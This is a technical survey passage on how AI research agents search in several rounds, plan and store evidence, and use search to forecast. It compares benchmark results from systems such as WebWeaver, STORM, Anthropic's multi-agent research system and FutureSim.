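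Li and colleagues trained WebThinker on harder tasks. They had it attempt each task several times and taught it to favour correct attempts over incorrect ones. Among correct attempts, they taught it to favour those with fewer tool calls. This training raised its score on WebWalkerQA from 41.9% to 46.5%.

AgentIR is a retriever that takes an agent's reasoning as input along with its query, R(τ, q). An ordinary retriever receives only the query, R(q), which is often ambiguous when it comes from the middle of an investigation. In an example from the paper, an agent looking for an award-winning artist searches for "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric" on its eighth turn. An ordinary retriever matches this to video game studios, but the agent's reasoning just before the search shows that the award is a Grammy, the target is a piece of music, and its style is probably progressive house.

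To train AgentIR, Chen and colleagues ran an agent on questions with known answers. At each search, a language model that could see the answer ranked the candidate documents, which produced 5,238 training examples. On BrowseComp-Plus, the open agent Tongyi-DeepResearch had an accuracy of 48.7% with the original retriever and 66.3% with AgentIR, and its searches fell from 31 to 26 per question. Two other agents that were not used in training gained 19 and 14 percentage points.

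These are large gains for a change that doesn't alter the agent. Chen and colleagues say this is partly because the reasoning omits findings that turned out to be wrong or outdated. But several of the same researchers built both the retriever and the benchmark, which uses a fixed collection. An agent that relies on a commercial search engine can't simply swap in a different retriever.

### BrowseComp scores, 2025 and 2026

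When BrowseComp launched, GPT-4o answered 0.6% of the questions correctly without browsing and 1.9% with it, according to the software company Galileo (2026). OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent trained for long searches, answered 51.5% correctly. Web access alone therefore isn't enough, but the way OpenAI made the questions exaggerates the contrast.

InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025) describes how writers created the BrowseComp questions. They started from a fact and worked backwards to a question that made it hard to find. They checked that the answer didn't appear on the first page of results for five different Google searches, and that GPT-4o couldn't answer the question with or without browsing. GPT-4o's score was therefore bound to be close to zero. The writers also checked that an early version of Deep Research couldn't answer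 the question, so Deep Research's 51.5% score is harder to attribute to how the questions were chosen. The score still doesn't isolate the effect of repeated searching, because Deep Research also had a different model and different training.

By September 2026, the best models were scoring close to the maximum. OpenAI reported 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, the top score listed by Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, was 92.2%, from four GPT-5.6 Sol agents working in parallel.

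OpenRouter provides a better test of the effect of search rounds by keeping the model fixed and changing how many turns it can use to search. The model can run several queries in a turn, so a limit of one turn is close to one-round search. The table shows the share of correct answers and the average cost per question with Perplexity's search engine.

| Model | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
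| Claude Opus 5 | 35.8% ($0.14) | 66.5% ($0.51) | 89.0% ($0.99) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.3% ($0.20) | 65.2% ($0.29) | 82.4% ($0.50) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.7% ($0.017) | 57.0% ($0.037) | 74.0% ($0.099) |

When the program instead ran a single search on the question before the model started, Claude Opus 5 scored 11% to 12%, though it also ran at a lower reasoning effort. This suggests much of the one-turn score depends on letting the model write its own queries.

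The table probably overstates how much evidence one turn misses. In OpenRouter's sample run, the model with the small budget used its turn on two broad searches and then stopped without answering, which counts as wrong. Some failures may therefore be runs that ended too early. The number of questions also varies between configurations, and the models could read only extracts from the search results, not full pages. But the gains appear in all three models and are far too large for these problems to explain entirely.

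### When one round is enough, and what more rounds cost

BrowseComp deliberately uses questions that one search wouldn't answer, and most questions aren't like that. According to InfoQ, models with quick browsing tools had already saturated SimpleQA, OpenAI's earlier test of short factual questions, by the time BrowseComp launched. One round can also be enough for a larger task if the queries don't depend on each other. Someone who wants the current policy rates of ten central banks can send ten queries at once, and an empty row in the resulting table is easy to spot.

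Better queries can also produce much of the gain that people credit to extra rounds of search. Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, three search methods on WebWalkerQA. It scored 15.3% when the program searched for the original question, 30.7% when the model first split the question into several queries, and 30.9% when it could search repeatedly in a fixed loop. The loop by itself added almost nothing over splitting the question. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, all three methods scored between 31% and 33%. The same model reached 41.9% in the WebThinker scaffold, where it could search in the middle of its reasoning and follow links.

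Search can even make answers worse. On a sample from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, QwQ-32B scored 9.6% without search and 7.2% with one round of search. Splitting the question into several queries, or searching in a loop, only brought the score back to 9.6%.

Systems that write long answers don't always search much either. *An Open and Reproducible Deep Research Agent for Long-Form Question Answering* (Yamada, Ikeda and colleagues, 2025) describes a winning entry in a competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The agent had no limit on searches, but averaged 1.03 per question before its final training and 1.20 after it. The training raised the clarity score from 6.7 to 8.2, but factuality only from 43.4 to 44.3. The factuality measure checks answers against ten key points from web pages that users had visited, and a score of 44 suggests that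 the answers missed or got wrong more than half of them. Winning the competition with about one search per question doesn't show that the agent found everything an analyst would need.

Extra rounds take more time and money. For Claude Opus 5, going from one turn to 25 raised the average cost in OpenRouter's test from 14 to 99 cents and the average time from 48 seconds to just under two minutes. Extra searches also bring diminishing returns. When gpt-oss-120B went from medium to high reasoning effort on BrowseComp-Plus, its searches per question nearly doubled, from under 10 to 18, but its accuracy rose only from 37.6% to 42.9%. When Chen and colleagues replaced BM25 with a better retriever, most models searched less and still answered more questions correctly.

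The budgets behind the best published scores can be much larger. Steel.dev lists a budget of ten million tokens per run for Claude Opus 5's score of 90.8%. At the listed price of $5 per million input tokens, using all of it would cost at least $50 before discounts. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) uses a subset of 120 BrowseComp questions because the full set costs too much for many academic labs. But a cheap model with many rounds can beat an expensive one with a single round. GPT-5.6 Luna with 25 turns got 74.0% of OpenRouter's questions right for about 10 cents each, while Claude Opus 5 with one turn got 35.8% right for 14 cents each.

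## How do research agents plan their work and keep track of evidence?

A limit of 25 turns or ten million tokens lets an agent search for longer, but the agent still needs a way to decide what to search for next and when it has enough evidence. In ReAct and similar loops, the model makes both decisions at every turn from whatever is in its context window. Most research agents also keep a record of their findings and a plan they can check those findings against.

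### What a plan adds to a chain of searches

A plan makes gaps easier to detect. In the earlier example of a company with five factories, if the plan had a line for each factory, the missing factory's line would be empty. In the earlier coverage calculation, a system that detected half of its gaps found all ten facts in two rounds 57% of the time. If a checklist helped it detect nine gaps in ten, the figure would be about 83%. But this works only for facts that the plan covers. If the company has a sixth factory that the plan omits, no empty line would show that it is missing.

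A plan also divides the work, so an agent can look up inflation figures without keeping everything about the central bank's voting members in context. It can also run independent searches at the same time.

Finally, a plan helps the agent decide when to stop. Without one, some models stop too early, as Qwen3-32B did on BrowseComp-Plus, and others search for too long. *SearchArt* (2026), a Huawei team's paper on training search agents, reports that many of the team's training runs overflowed the context window because the model kept making repetitive searches that yielded little.

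### The general algorithm

Designs differ in the details, but most are versions of the following procedure:

1. Scope: settle what the request means and what the finished report must contain.
2. Plan: write a list of sub-questions, each with a test for when it is complete.
3. Search: choose an open item and send queries for it.
4. Record: save each useful extract with its source, its date and an identifier, and attach the identifier to the item.
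5. Compare: check every item against its test.
6. Revise: add, split, reword or drop items in the light of what has turned up. If any are still open and the budget allows, return to step 3.
7. Write: compose the report from the plan and the attached extracts. If a sentence turns out to have no support, reopen the item and return to step 3.

Suppose an agent runs this on the request from the first section, for a probability that the central bank will cut its policy rate by 30 June and two pages of justification. In step 1 it decides that a cut announced in June counts even if it takes effect in July. After one round of searching, its plan might look like this:

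| Item | Complete when | State after one round |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings before 30 June | The bank's own calendar gives the dates | Complete: two meetings |
| Inflation | The three latest monthly figures are in the store | Complete |
| Wages | The latest figure and any revision are in the store | Open: a speech mentions a revision |
| Voting members' views | Each member has a statement since the last meeting | Open: six of nine |
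| Market expectations | A price is less than a week old | Complete |
| Past cuts | There is a count of cuts and of comparable meetings | Not started |

In step 6 the agent adds a line for the wage revision. It has also found a newspaper report that a cut is likely and minutes that suggest otherwise, so it adds a line on the newspaper's source. In the next round, it finds that the three remaining members have made no public statement. More searching won't complete that item, so the agent closes it as unavailable and has to acknowledge the gap in its report. Without a plan, it would have had six statements and no record that there should be nine.

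Agents use different tests to decide when to stop researching. In *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (Prateek, 2026), a model reads the plan and all the findings and estimates how much of the research is done. The agent writes its report when the estimate reaches 90% or the retries run out. Because the estimate measures progress on the plan, an agent with a poor plan can also reach 90%. Wonnink's (2026) master's thesis, *Improving Completeness in Deep Research Agents through Targeted Enrichment*, tests for diminishing returns instead. Its agent, HERO, stops searching on a sub-question when fewer than 10% of the documents in a batch yield anything new to cite, though it allows one more poor batch first. This saves money, but a bad query can also produce a poor batch.

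SearchArt's training influences when the model stops by basing part of the reward on how many of the 100 allowed turns a run uses. A run gets the full score for this part if it uses between 20 and 70 turns, and a penalty if it uses fewer than 10 or more than 80. The model learns how long a run should usually last, which is only a rough guide to whether a particular run is finished.

### STORM's simulated conversations

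*Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao et al., 2024) describes a system called STORM. Although STORM is old for this field, its tests isolate the parts of planning better than most later tests do.

STORM first collects the tables of contents of Wikipedia articles on related topics. The model uses these to derive five perspectives on the given topic, and the program adds a sixth for basic facts. For the opening ceremony of the 2022 Winter Olympics, one perspective might be an event planner's, with questions about transport and budgets. The model then simulates a conversation of up to five rounds for each perspective. In each round, a "writer" asks a question, the system searches the web, and an "expert" answers from the results. Each question can build on earlier answers. The model then drafts an outline from the topic alone and improves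 it using the conversations. It writes each section from the sources that best match the section's headings.

The researchers tested the outlines on 100 recent Wikipedia articles. GPT-4's outlines contained 45.9% of the names in the human authors' headings. This fell to 42.7% without the perspectives, and to 39.3% when the model had to write all its questions at once instead of in conversation. The number of different sources fell from about 100 to 54 without perspectives and to 40 without conversation.

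All three versions used the same number of questions, so this is close to the comparison missing from BrowseComp-Plus between queries written in advance and queries that build on earlier results. The match isn't exact, because the system could turn one question into several search queries. The conversations produced two and a half times as many sources, though not necessarily better ones.

Shao and colleagues also removed the outline and had the model write the article straight from the conversations. An automated grader's scores, on a five-point scale, fell from 4.88 to 4.37 for coverage and from 4.45 to 3.35 for relevance. The share of names from the human article that appeared in STORM's version fell by almost half, from 14.1% to 7.4%. The score for organisation rose slightly, from 4.82 to 4.87, although an outline ought to help organisation most.

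Removing the outline also removed section-by-section writing, so the test can't separate their effects. A simpler system in the same study searched once, wrote an outline and then searched again using the section titles. It scored 4.70 for coverage and included 12.6% of the names. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having an outline and writing to it, and STORM's more elaborate way of producing one seems to add less.

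Ten experienced Wikipedia editors compared 20 pairs of articles, each with one article from STORM and one from the simpler system. Two editors judged each pair, and STORM's article was preferred in 26 of the 40 judgments. The editors rated STORM's articles as better organised (4.00 against 3.25 out of 7) but no easier to verify (3.80 against 3.85). When they preferred the simpler system's article, a common reason was that STORM had linked facts in ways its sources didn't support. A model has more opportunities to make such links when it draws on a hundred sources.

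### Fixed plans and WebWeaver's changing outline

STORM finalizes its outline after the research is done, while other systems write the outline before they search and then follow it. In *WebWeaver*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) object to both orders. An outline written first depends on what the model learned in training, which may be out of date. For the interest-rate question, it might list voting members who have since left. If the search comes first, no outline guides it, and the outline written afterward can cover only what the search happened to find.

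Fixed plans do have two advantages: their cost is predictable, and the system can research all the items at once. Wonnink's HERO is a compromise that caps the number of research rounds but, after summarising the findings on a sub-question, can send a few follow-up queries where the summary looks incomplete.

WebWeaver, developed largely at Alibaba, lets the outline and the search influence each other. One agent, the planner, can search, write the outline or stop. When it searches, a cheaper model picks out relevant results and reads the pages. For each page, it sends the planner a short summary and saves quotations and data in an evidence store under an identifier. When the planner writes or rewrites the outline, it attaches these identifiers to the entries they support. The planner can then identify entries with little evidence and search for more.

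A second agent, the writer, works through the outline one section at a time. It uses the section's identifiers to retrieve the extracts, reasons about them and writes the section. The program then replaces the extracts in the writer's context with a placeholder, so the evidence for section one doesn't take up space needed for the evidence for section two.

On a typical task with Claude Sonnet 4, the planner made about 16 searches with 20 queries, saved 112 pages and ended with an outline of nearly 4,900 tokens. The store held about 67,000 tokens of evidence. The writer took about 25 steps to produce a report of 26,000 tokens. But the outline changed less than the description suggests, since the planner did only one round of outlining in 15% of tasks and two in another 59%.

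The main test was DeepResearch Bench, which has 100 research tasks in 22 fields. A language model grades each report against a reference report, and a score of 50 means the two are equally good. WebWeaver scored 50.8 with Qwen3-235B, an open model, and 50.5 with Claude Sonnet 4. The leading commercial products on the leaderboard in September 2025 scored 49.7 (Google's Gemini), 46.5 (OpenAI) and 45.0 (Anthropic). A more informative comparison is with a plain ReAct loop using the same Qwen model and tools, which scored 46.2. WebWeaver's scaffold therefore added 4.6 points, although it probably also used more computation.

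Two ablations, tests that remove or replace one part of a system, suggest where the gain comes from. To test the outline, Li, Guan and colleagues had the writer produce a report from each version of the outline on tasks that had three rounds of outlining. The average score rose from 48.2 with the first outline to 49.3 with the second and 49.6 with the third. Comprehensiveness and insight each improved by about two points, while readability didn't improve. The later outlines could cite evidence that the planner found after writing the first one, so some of this small gain may come from extra searching.

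In a test of the writer, putting the entire evidence store in its context at once lowered the score from 50.5 to 46.0 and the share of citations that supported their claims from 92% to 87%. Giving the writer only the relevant evidence therefore mattered about three times as much as revising the outline.

Prateek reports a much larger gain with an agent that reconsiders its plan after every query. It scored 46.2 on DeepResearch Bench, while his earlier system with a fixed plan scored 34.7. But the new agent also had three differently configured copies of the model answer every query and merged their answers, so the 11.5-point gain can't all be attributed to changing the plan.

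WebWeaver's writer can retrieve evidence already collected, write and stop, but it can't search for more. If a wage figure in section six turns out to have no source, the writer can't send the planner back to find one. WebWeaver can return to searching only from the outline stage, so it lacks the last part of step 7.

### Planning learned in training

OpenAI's deep research, at least as the company described it at launch, differs from all of these designs. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) explains that a version of its o3 reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning on difficult browsing tasks, where it learned to plan and carry out a long series of steps, to backtrack, and to change direction when it found something unexpected. *SFR-DeepResearch* (2025), a paper on training similar agents, classes deep research as a single-agent system, so it has no separate planner and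 writer like WebWeaver's.

According to OpenAI's safety documentation for the system, the training tasks ranged from questions with a known answer to open-ended requests. A reasoning model graded responses to the open-ended requests using a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should meet. Training never required the system to produce an outline, but it reinforced planning if planning led to better grades.

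In an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital three weeks after the launch, one of the product's leads argued that training a model directly for the desired outcome works much better than joining models not trained for the task. A model that learns to plan can adjust the amount of planning to the question, whereas a scaffold with six perspectives applies all six to every topic. But this kind of training is expensive. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) find that training a whole multi-agent system this way is still impractical, so most researchers train only a single planner that uses search and other tools.

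At launch, deep research answered 26.6% of Humanity's Last Exam correctly, compared with 9.1% for o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, but only deep research could browse and run code. On GAIA it scored 67.4%, against a previous best of 63.6%. OpenAI found that it passed more expert-level tasks when it could make more tool calls. These results don't isolate the effect of planning, because deep research has no separate plan that could be removed for comparison. Unlike Humanity's Last Exam and GAIA, DeepResearch Bench grades reports. Deep research scored 46.5 on it, almost the same as the 46.2 for the plain ReAct loop with a newer Qwen model.

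OpenAI said the system could have trouble telling authoritative information from rumour and often failed to convey uncertainty, both of which matter to an analyst. It took 5 to 30 minutes to produce each report. The user could see a summary of its steps and sources, but not a list of what a report had to cover to be complete.

Training and a scaffold can work together. SearchArt trained Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, and ran it in a scaffold much like WebWeaver's. Training raised the model's DeepResearch Bench score from 44.7 to 52.6, above the scores of all the 2025 products discussed earlier. SearchArt compares models and stages of training but not scaffolds, so the result is evidence that the training helped.

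### When the evidence fills the window

Both kinds of agent accumulate more text than a model can use well. *SearchArt* describes how search results and web pages can fill the context window and interrupt the research. It also describes how, well before that point, irrelevant and repeated material dilutes the useful evidence. The model then makes worse decisions about what to do next, and the final report is more likely to contain contradictions and misplaced citations. A larger window does little to prevent this dilution, although it takes longer to fill.

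The most drastic remedy is to delete the whole history of tool calls and start again. SearchArt does this for short-answer questions like those in BrowseComp when the context reaches a set size. It can work well because a long run has often followed a wrong lead. In SearchArt's comparison table, several open models score higher on BrowseComp with some form of context management. DeepSeek-V3.2 goes from 51.4% to 67.6%, GLM 5 from 62.0% to 75.9% and Kimi K2.5 from 60.6% to 74.9%. Resets also let the agent use far more tokens in total, so cleaner context is only part of the explanation. An agent writing a research report can't use this method because it would lose its sources.

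A less drastic option is to replace each page with a few sentences on whatever the agent was looking for, but this loses anything that seemed irrelevant at the time. Suppose the agent opens a statistics office's page to find the inflation rate, and the page has a footnote about a revision to the wage data. A summary about inflation will probably omit the footnote, and when the agent later needs it, nothing in its context indicates where to look. SearchArt's training tools partly address this by caching the full page instead of the summary, so a second visit with a different goal produces a different summary, but the agent still needs a reason to go back.

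An evidence store keeps more of the detail. SearchArt's store has two layers. The working memory contains short summaries, the outline and the main findings, which the model sees when it decides what to do. The other layer stores the full pages and the links between citations and sources. The program removes duplicates and useless pages, such as login screens, before storing anything. After each change to the outline, an automatic review looks for gaps and can start another round of searching. When planning ends, the program clears the context and writes the chapters in parallel, each from its own part of the outline and the extracts cited there. Ordinary code then compiles the reference list from the store, so the model can't invent an entry.

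Even when an agent stores its evidence, some of it never reaches the report. WebWeaver's writer retrieves extracts only through the identifiers in the outline, so it won't see a useful quotation that the planner saved but never attached to an entry. STORM, which picks sources by their similarity to the section headings, could still find that quotation but would also bring in more irrelevant material. The agent also has to choose what to save. An item on Anthropic's engineering page in November 2026 describes the same difficulty for agents that learn from experience, which have to decide what is worth remembering before they know what comes next.

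Storing evidence does not ensure that the model uses it correctly. When Li, Guan and colleagues ran WebWeaver with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, only 25% of its citations supported their claims, compared with 92% for Claude Sonnet 4 in the same scaffold. Both models had access to correct identifiers and saved extracts.

### Sub-agents that return only findings

A system can also keep the clutter out of the main context by giving each part of the search to a separate model call with its own context window. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how the company did this for Claude's Research feature. A lead agent analyses the request, writes a plan and saves it outside its context window, because anything beyond 200,000 tokens gets cut off. It then starts several sub-agents, which search at the same time and return their findings. If the lead agent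 decides these are not enough, it starts more sub-agents. Once it has finished, a separate citation agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

Most of what the sub-agents read never reaches the lead agent. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's guidance, reports that a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and typically returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. If five sub-agents each read 50,000 tokens, the lead agent gets at most 10,000 tokens with summaries of that length, instead of 250,000.

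On an internal Anthropic test, a system with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 by itself. One example task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed, while the lead agent divided the companies among sub-agents and succeeded. This task is ideal for sub-agents because each company's board can be looked up independently.

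In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many. If these figures held in the test, the multi-agent system used almost four times as many tokens as the single agent. Anthropic writes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help to use enough tokens. In its analysis of BrowseComp results, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% gain therefore doesn't show how much the design helps when both systems use the same number of tokens.

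Sub-agents also lose connections between parts of the work. Anthropic considers them a poor fit for tasks whose parts depend on each other or need shared context. In the interest-rate example, the sub-agent that reads the speeches might learn of the wage revision while the one on wages reports the old figure. The lead agent can correct this only if the revision appears in a summary. Prateek calls this "siloed knowledge" and avoids it by having one agent work through the plan in sequence, with access to everything found so far.

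Wonnink deliberately isolates his search branches. In a report on vertical farming, the branch on water has no access to the energy branch's findings, so the two are less likely to converge on the same pages. This separation helps an agent cover more of the topic but makes it harder to connect facts across branches. A plan can partly avoid this problem by putting dependent questions in the same branch, if the dependence is apparent in advance.

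The lead agent also has to delegate well. In his notes on Anthropic's post, Simon Willison quotes its account of early failures: agents started 50 sub-agents for simple queries, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist and distracted each other with updates. They also chose pages designed to rank highly in search engines over academic PDFs. Anthropic corrected much of this through prompts. Each sub-agent now gets a goal, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear task limits. The lead agent starts three to five sub-agents at a time, which, combined with parallel tool calls, cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries.

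### The products in late 2026

The public descriptions of these designs are older than the models that now run them. OpenAI has updated its launch page, most recently in February 2026, but none of the updates includes a new description of how the planning works. The February update let users restrict searches to sites they trust, connect other applications and follow a run as it happens. Users can also interrupt the run to refine the request or add sources, which means they can do part of step 6 themselves. This is useful because a user may recognise a bad plan sooner than the model does.

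Anthropic's *Claude takes research to new places* (2025), updated with an editor's note about October 2026 changes to subscription plans, still describes Research as a search across the web and the user's own work material. The 2025 engineering post remains the fullest account of the planning behind it. Both companies have replaced their models several times since then, so the scores above are evidence about the designs, not the current quality of the products.

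### How planning goes wrong

The worst planning error is omission, because later steps proceed as if nothing were missing. *DRBench* (2025), which is unrelated to DeepResearch Bench, contains a clear case. Its 100 tasks require agents to combine public web pages with the files, emails and chats of invented companies. One task asks how a grocery chain called Lee's Market can use FSMA 204, a US rule on tracing food, to improve food safety and customer trust.

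The company's files don't mention FSMA 204, so an agent has to look it up on the web. The question named the rule, but no agent found it. The agents had reduced the question to its general themes and searched for phrases such as "food safety best practices" and "grocery store customer trust." A plan with one item on safety and another on trust can be 100% complete without covering the regulation. To catch the omission, an agent would have to compare the plan with the original request, because comparing the findings with the plan won't reveal it.

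A more elaborate plan doesn't necessarily help. DRBench compares several ways of planning in its own agent, with GPT-4o as the model. A simple plan is a short list of sub-questions. A complex plan also specifies areas to investigate, expected sources and criteria for success. With adaptive actions, the agent chooses new steps after each round to fill gaps. The table shows the share of planted facts that the agent found, and the share of its reported facts that their cited sources supported.

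| Planning | Planted facts found | Reported facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 13.2% | 58.0% |
| Simple plan | 13.4% | 62.1% |
| Complex plan | 13.3% | 59.5% |
| Adaptive actions | 16.0% | 60.4% |
| Simple plan and adaptive actions | 14.8% | 55.3% |
| Complex plan and adaptive actions | 14.2% | 52.1% |

Writing a plan in advance made almost no difference to what the agent found. Choosing new steps along the way helped a little. Doing both was worse on both measures than only choosing steps along the way. The most demanding combination had the least reliable facts. The researchers suspect that the overlapping instructions made the planning redundant or unstable.

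GPT-5, a stronger model, found far more facts but had the same problem. The complex plan raised the share of facts it found from 36.5% to 37.5% but lowered the share supported from 72.1% to 62.3%. When the researchers gave GPT-5 the files directly, so that it didn't have to find them in the company's applications, the complex plan improved both figures slightly. This suggests that a demanding plan does the most harm when the agent already has a lot to manage. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the complex plan was worthwhile even when the model had to find the files in the applications, raising the share of facts found from 22.6% to 28.2% and lowering the share supported by little more than a percentage point.

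Wonnink tries to prevent omissions mathematically. HERO has a model write more queries than it needs, then selects a varied subset. If V is the pool of candidates and u the user's question, it looks for the set Q of k queries that maximises

F(Q) = Σ_{v∈V} max(α · sim(u, v), max_{q∈Q} sim(v, q))

where sim measures similarity in meaning and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Each candidate v counts as covered to the extent that it resembles either a chosen query or the original question. Five rewordings of one query would leave the other candidates uncovered, so they score badly as a set. Finding the best set is slow, but picking the most useful query at each step guarantees at least 63% of the maximum score.

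The guarantee applies only to queries in the pool, so if the model didn't write any about the wage revision or FSMA 204, none can be selected. The wording of the request can also bias the whole pool. Wonnink found that HERO tended to adopt the position implied by the question, much as Nakano and colleagues feared WebGPT would. One of his test queries was "why should the death penalty be allowed". An agent could write a varied plan for that query and complete every item without searching for an argument against the death penalty.

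## Does searching in several rounds improve forecasts?

More rounds of search help a system find answers that are already on the web, but they don't necessarily improve its forecasts, because it can read relevant news without getting closer to the right probability. In 2024, researchers disagreed on whether search helped language models forecast at all. Since then, several teams have tested the same model on the same questions with different kinds of search. These comparisons are better evidence than the before-and-after scores of the hobbyist's bot.

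### An early success and two studies that found no benefit

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, describe a system that runs the same steps for every question:

1. GPT-4 writes search queries, some from the question itself and some from sub-questions.
2. A program sends them all to two news services.
3. GPT-3.5 rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, and the program drops the low-rated ones.
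4. GPT-3.5 summarises the rest, and the 15 most relevant summaries go to the forecasting models.
5. Two versions of GPT-4, one of them trained further on successful forecasts, reason about the question and produce three forecasts each.
6. The program combines the six forecasts into one probability.

The system searches in a single round, since it can't send another query after reading the articles. On 914 questions from five forecasting platforms, it had a Brier score of 0.179 (lower is better), compared with 0.149 for the human crowd and 0.208 for the best model without news. Search accounted for much of the improvement. With only the ordinary version of GPT-4, the system scored 0.206 without articles and 0.186 with them.

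Ezra Karger and colleagues got the opposite result on ForecastBench, a 498-question benchmark. According to Alur and colleagues, the best language-model forecaster in that study didn't search, and adding search made it less accurate.

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve models' forecasts on 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament. The models' combined forecasts were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from those of 925 people. The twelve included GPT-4 both with and without Bing, but the study found no evidence that internet access improved forecasts. But with only 31 questions, it could easily have missed an improvement the size of the one Halawi and colleagues measured.

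### Written-in-advance and adaptive queries compared

Alur and colleagues compared one round of three queries with adaptive search on ForecastBench, using OpenAI's o3. They ran each version with two unnamed commercial search providers. Without search, the Brier score was 0.1230.

| Search method | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Three queries written in advance | 0.1174 | 0.1217 |
| Adaptive search | 0.1140 | 0.1182 |

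Adaptive search improved the score by about 0.0034 with each provider. Switching from provider B to provider A improved it by about 0.0042, so the choice of search engine mattered at least as much as the chance to write follow-up queries. Alur and colleagues suggest that provider A did better because it returns direct answers, while provider B returns web pages with a lot of irrelevant text. The best adaptive run could also search Bridgewater's internal collection of news, so the results for provider B are the cleaner comparison of the two methods.

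These differences are too small for someone reading a single forecast to notice. On the same 498 questions, the complete AIA Forecaster beat the superforecasters by the same 0.0034, and Alur and colleagues treat that gap as statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.15). A gap between two versions of one system is easier to distinguish from chance than a gap between a machine and a group of people, because the two versions tend to make similar errors. The improvement also appeared with both providers, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

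The table offers one explanation for Karger's result. With provider B, three queries written in advance improved the score by only 0.0013 compared with no search. A team that tested only a set-up like this could reasonably have concluded that search doesn't help. Halawi and colleagues did get a clear benefit from one round, perhaps because they worked hard on writing queries and filtering articles.

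### The effect of market prices

Alur and colleagues' second explanation is that Karger's best forecaster received a prediction market price along with the question. People on these markets trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens, so the price serves as the crowd's probability. Because the price already reflects much of the news that a search would find, searching adds less. Halawi and colleagues' prompts did not include the crowd's forecast.

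Alur and colleagues ran their forecaster with and without market prices on the 76 ForecastBench questions that came from prediction markets. They blocked the main market websites so that the model couldn't look up the prices itself.

| Search method | Without market price | With market price |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Adaptive search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The price alone scored 0.096. Giving the model the price closed 42% of the gap between no search and adaptive search, and Alur and colleagues think this partly explains the earlier results. But in the same table, search improved the score almost as much with the price (by 0.028) as without it (by 0.031). The price therefore did little to reduce the benefit of a good search, though it might hide the small benefit of a weak one. Search quality seems to explain the earlier results better, but 76 questions are too few to be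 sure.

The test also shows that a price can make a weak forecaster look good. Karger's best forecaster scored 0.109 on these questions, so it would have scored better by repeating the price it received.

### FutureSim

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit from adaptive search on a harder kind of question. The study used a language model to write 330 questions from Al Jazeera articles about events between January and March 2026. The questions had no list of possible answers. For one, the forecasting model had to name up to five people who might be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister and give each a probability.

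An ordinary Brier score for yes-or-no questions doesn't fit this format, so Goel and colleagues use a version they call the Brier skill score:

skill = 1 − Σ (p(o) − y(o))²

The sum covers every outcome o that the model named, plus the true outcome if the model left it out. p(o) is the probability the model gave to o, and y(o) is 1 for the true outcome and 0 for the others. Higher scores are better. A model that is certain and right gets 1, one that is certain and wrong gets −1, and one that makes no forecast gets 0.

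Suppose the question is who will win the Super Bowl, and the Seattle Seahawks win. A model that gave Seattle 0.55, the Chiefs 0.25 and the 49ers 0.10 scores 1 − 0.45² − 0.25² − 0.10² = 0.725. If it instead gave the Chiefs 0.55, the Bills 0.20, Seattle 0.15 and the 49ers 0.10, it scores −0.075. That is lower than the 0 it would have scored by naming no teams, even though it included Seattle.

The researchers had GPT-5.5 forecast each question one day before its resolution date. With adaptive search, the model's most likely answer was correct 31.2% of the time. When a program instead searched once, using the question's title as the query, accuracy was about half that, and the skill score was far below zero, meaning the model did worse than if it had made no forecasts.

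This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of more rounds. The search tool returned five short extracts per query, and a question's title is often a poor query. A one-round system that wrote several queries would probably have done better, as Claude Opus 5 did in OpenRouter's BrowseComp test. FutureSim doesn't include this intermediate version, but Alur and colleagues' test does, which may be one reason the gains look so different.

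In FutureSim's main test, the agent works through the three months day by day, receiving new articles each day and revising any open forecast if it chooses. GPT-5.5 reached 24.8% accuracy in this test. When the researchers stopped adding articles after the first day, it reached only 17.9%, and its skill score eventually fell below zero. The agent kept revising its forecasts and became more confident without new evidence. Searching again is therefore useful only if there is new evidence to find, or if the agent can recognise that there is none.

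More evidence can improve a model's best guess without improving its probabilities. Accuracy was 31.2% when the model forecast each question separately on the last day and 24.8% when it updated daily, but the skill score was not much better. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the way the model distributed probability among the possible outcomes. The daily agent had a similar weakness, giving a probability of at least 0.5 to 27.4% of its wrong final answers.

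### When search makes forecasts worse

In some conditions, models forecast better without searching. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. The models forecast each question at five points between the market's opening and close, with and without adaptive search, and never received the market price.

*TimeSeek* defines its Brier skill score differently, as 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's. A score of zero means the model did as well as the market price, and a negative score means it did worse. Across all five time points combined, search improved every model's score by between 0.14 and 0.59, but it worsened the score in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time point.

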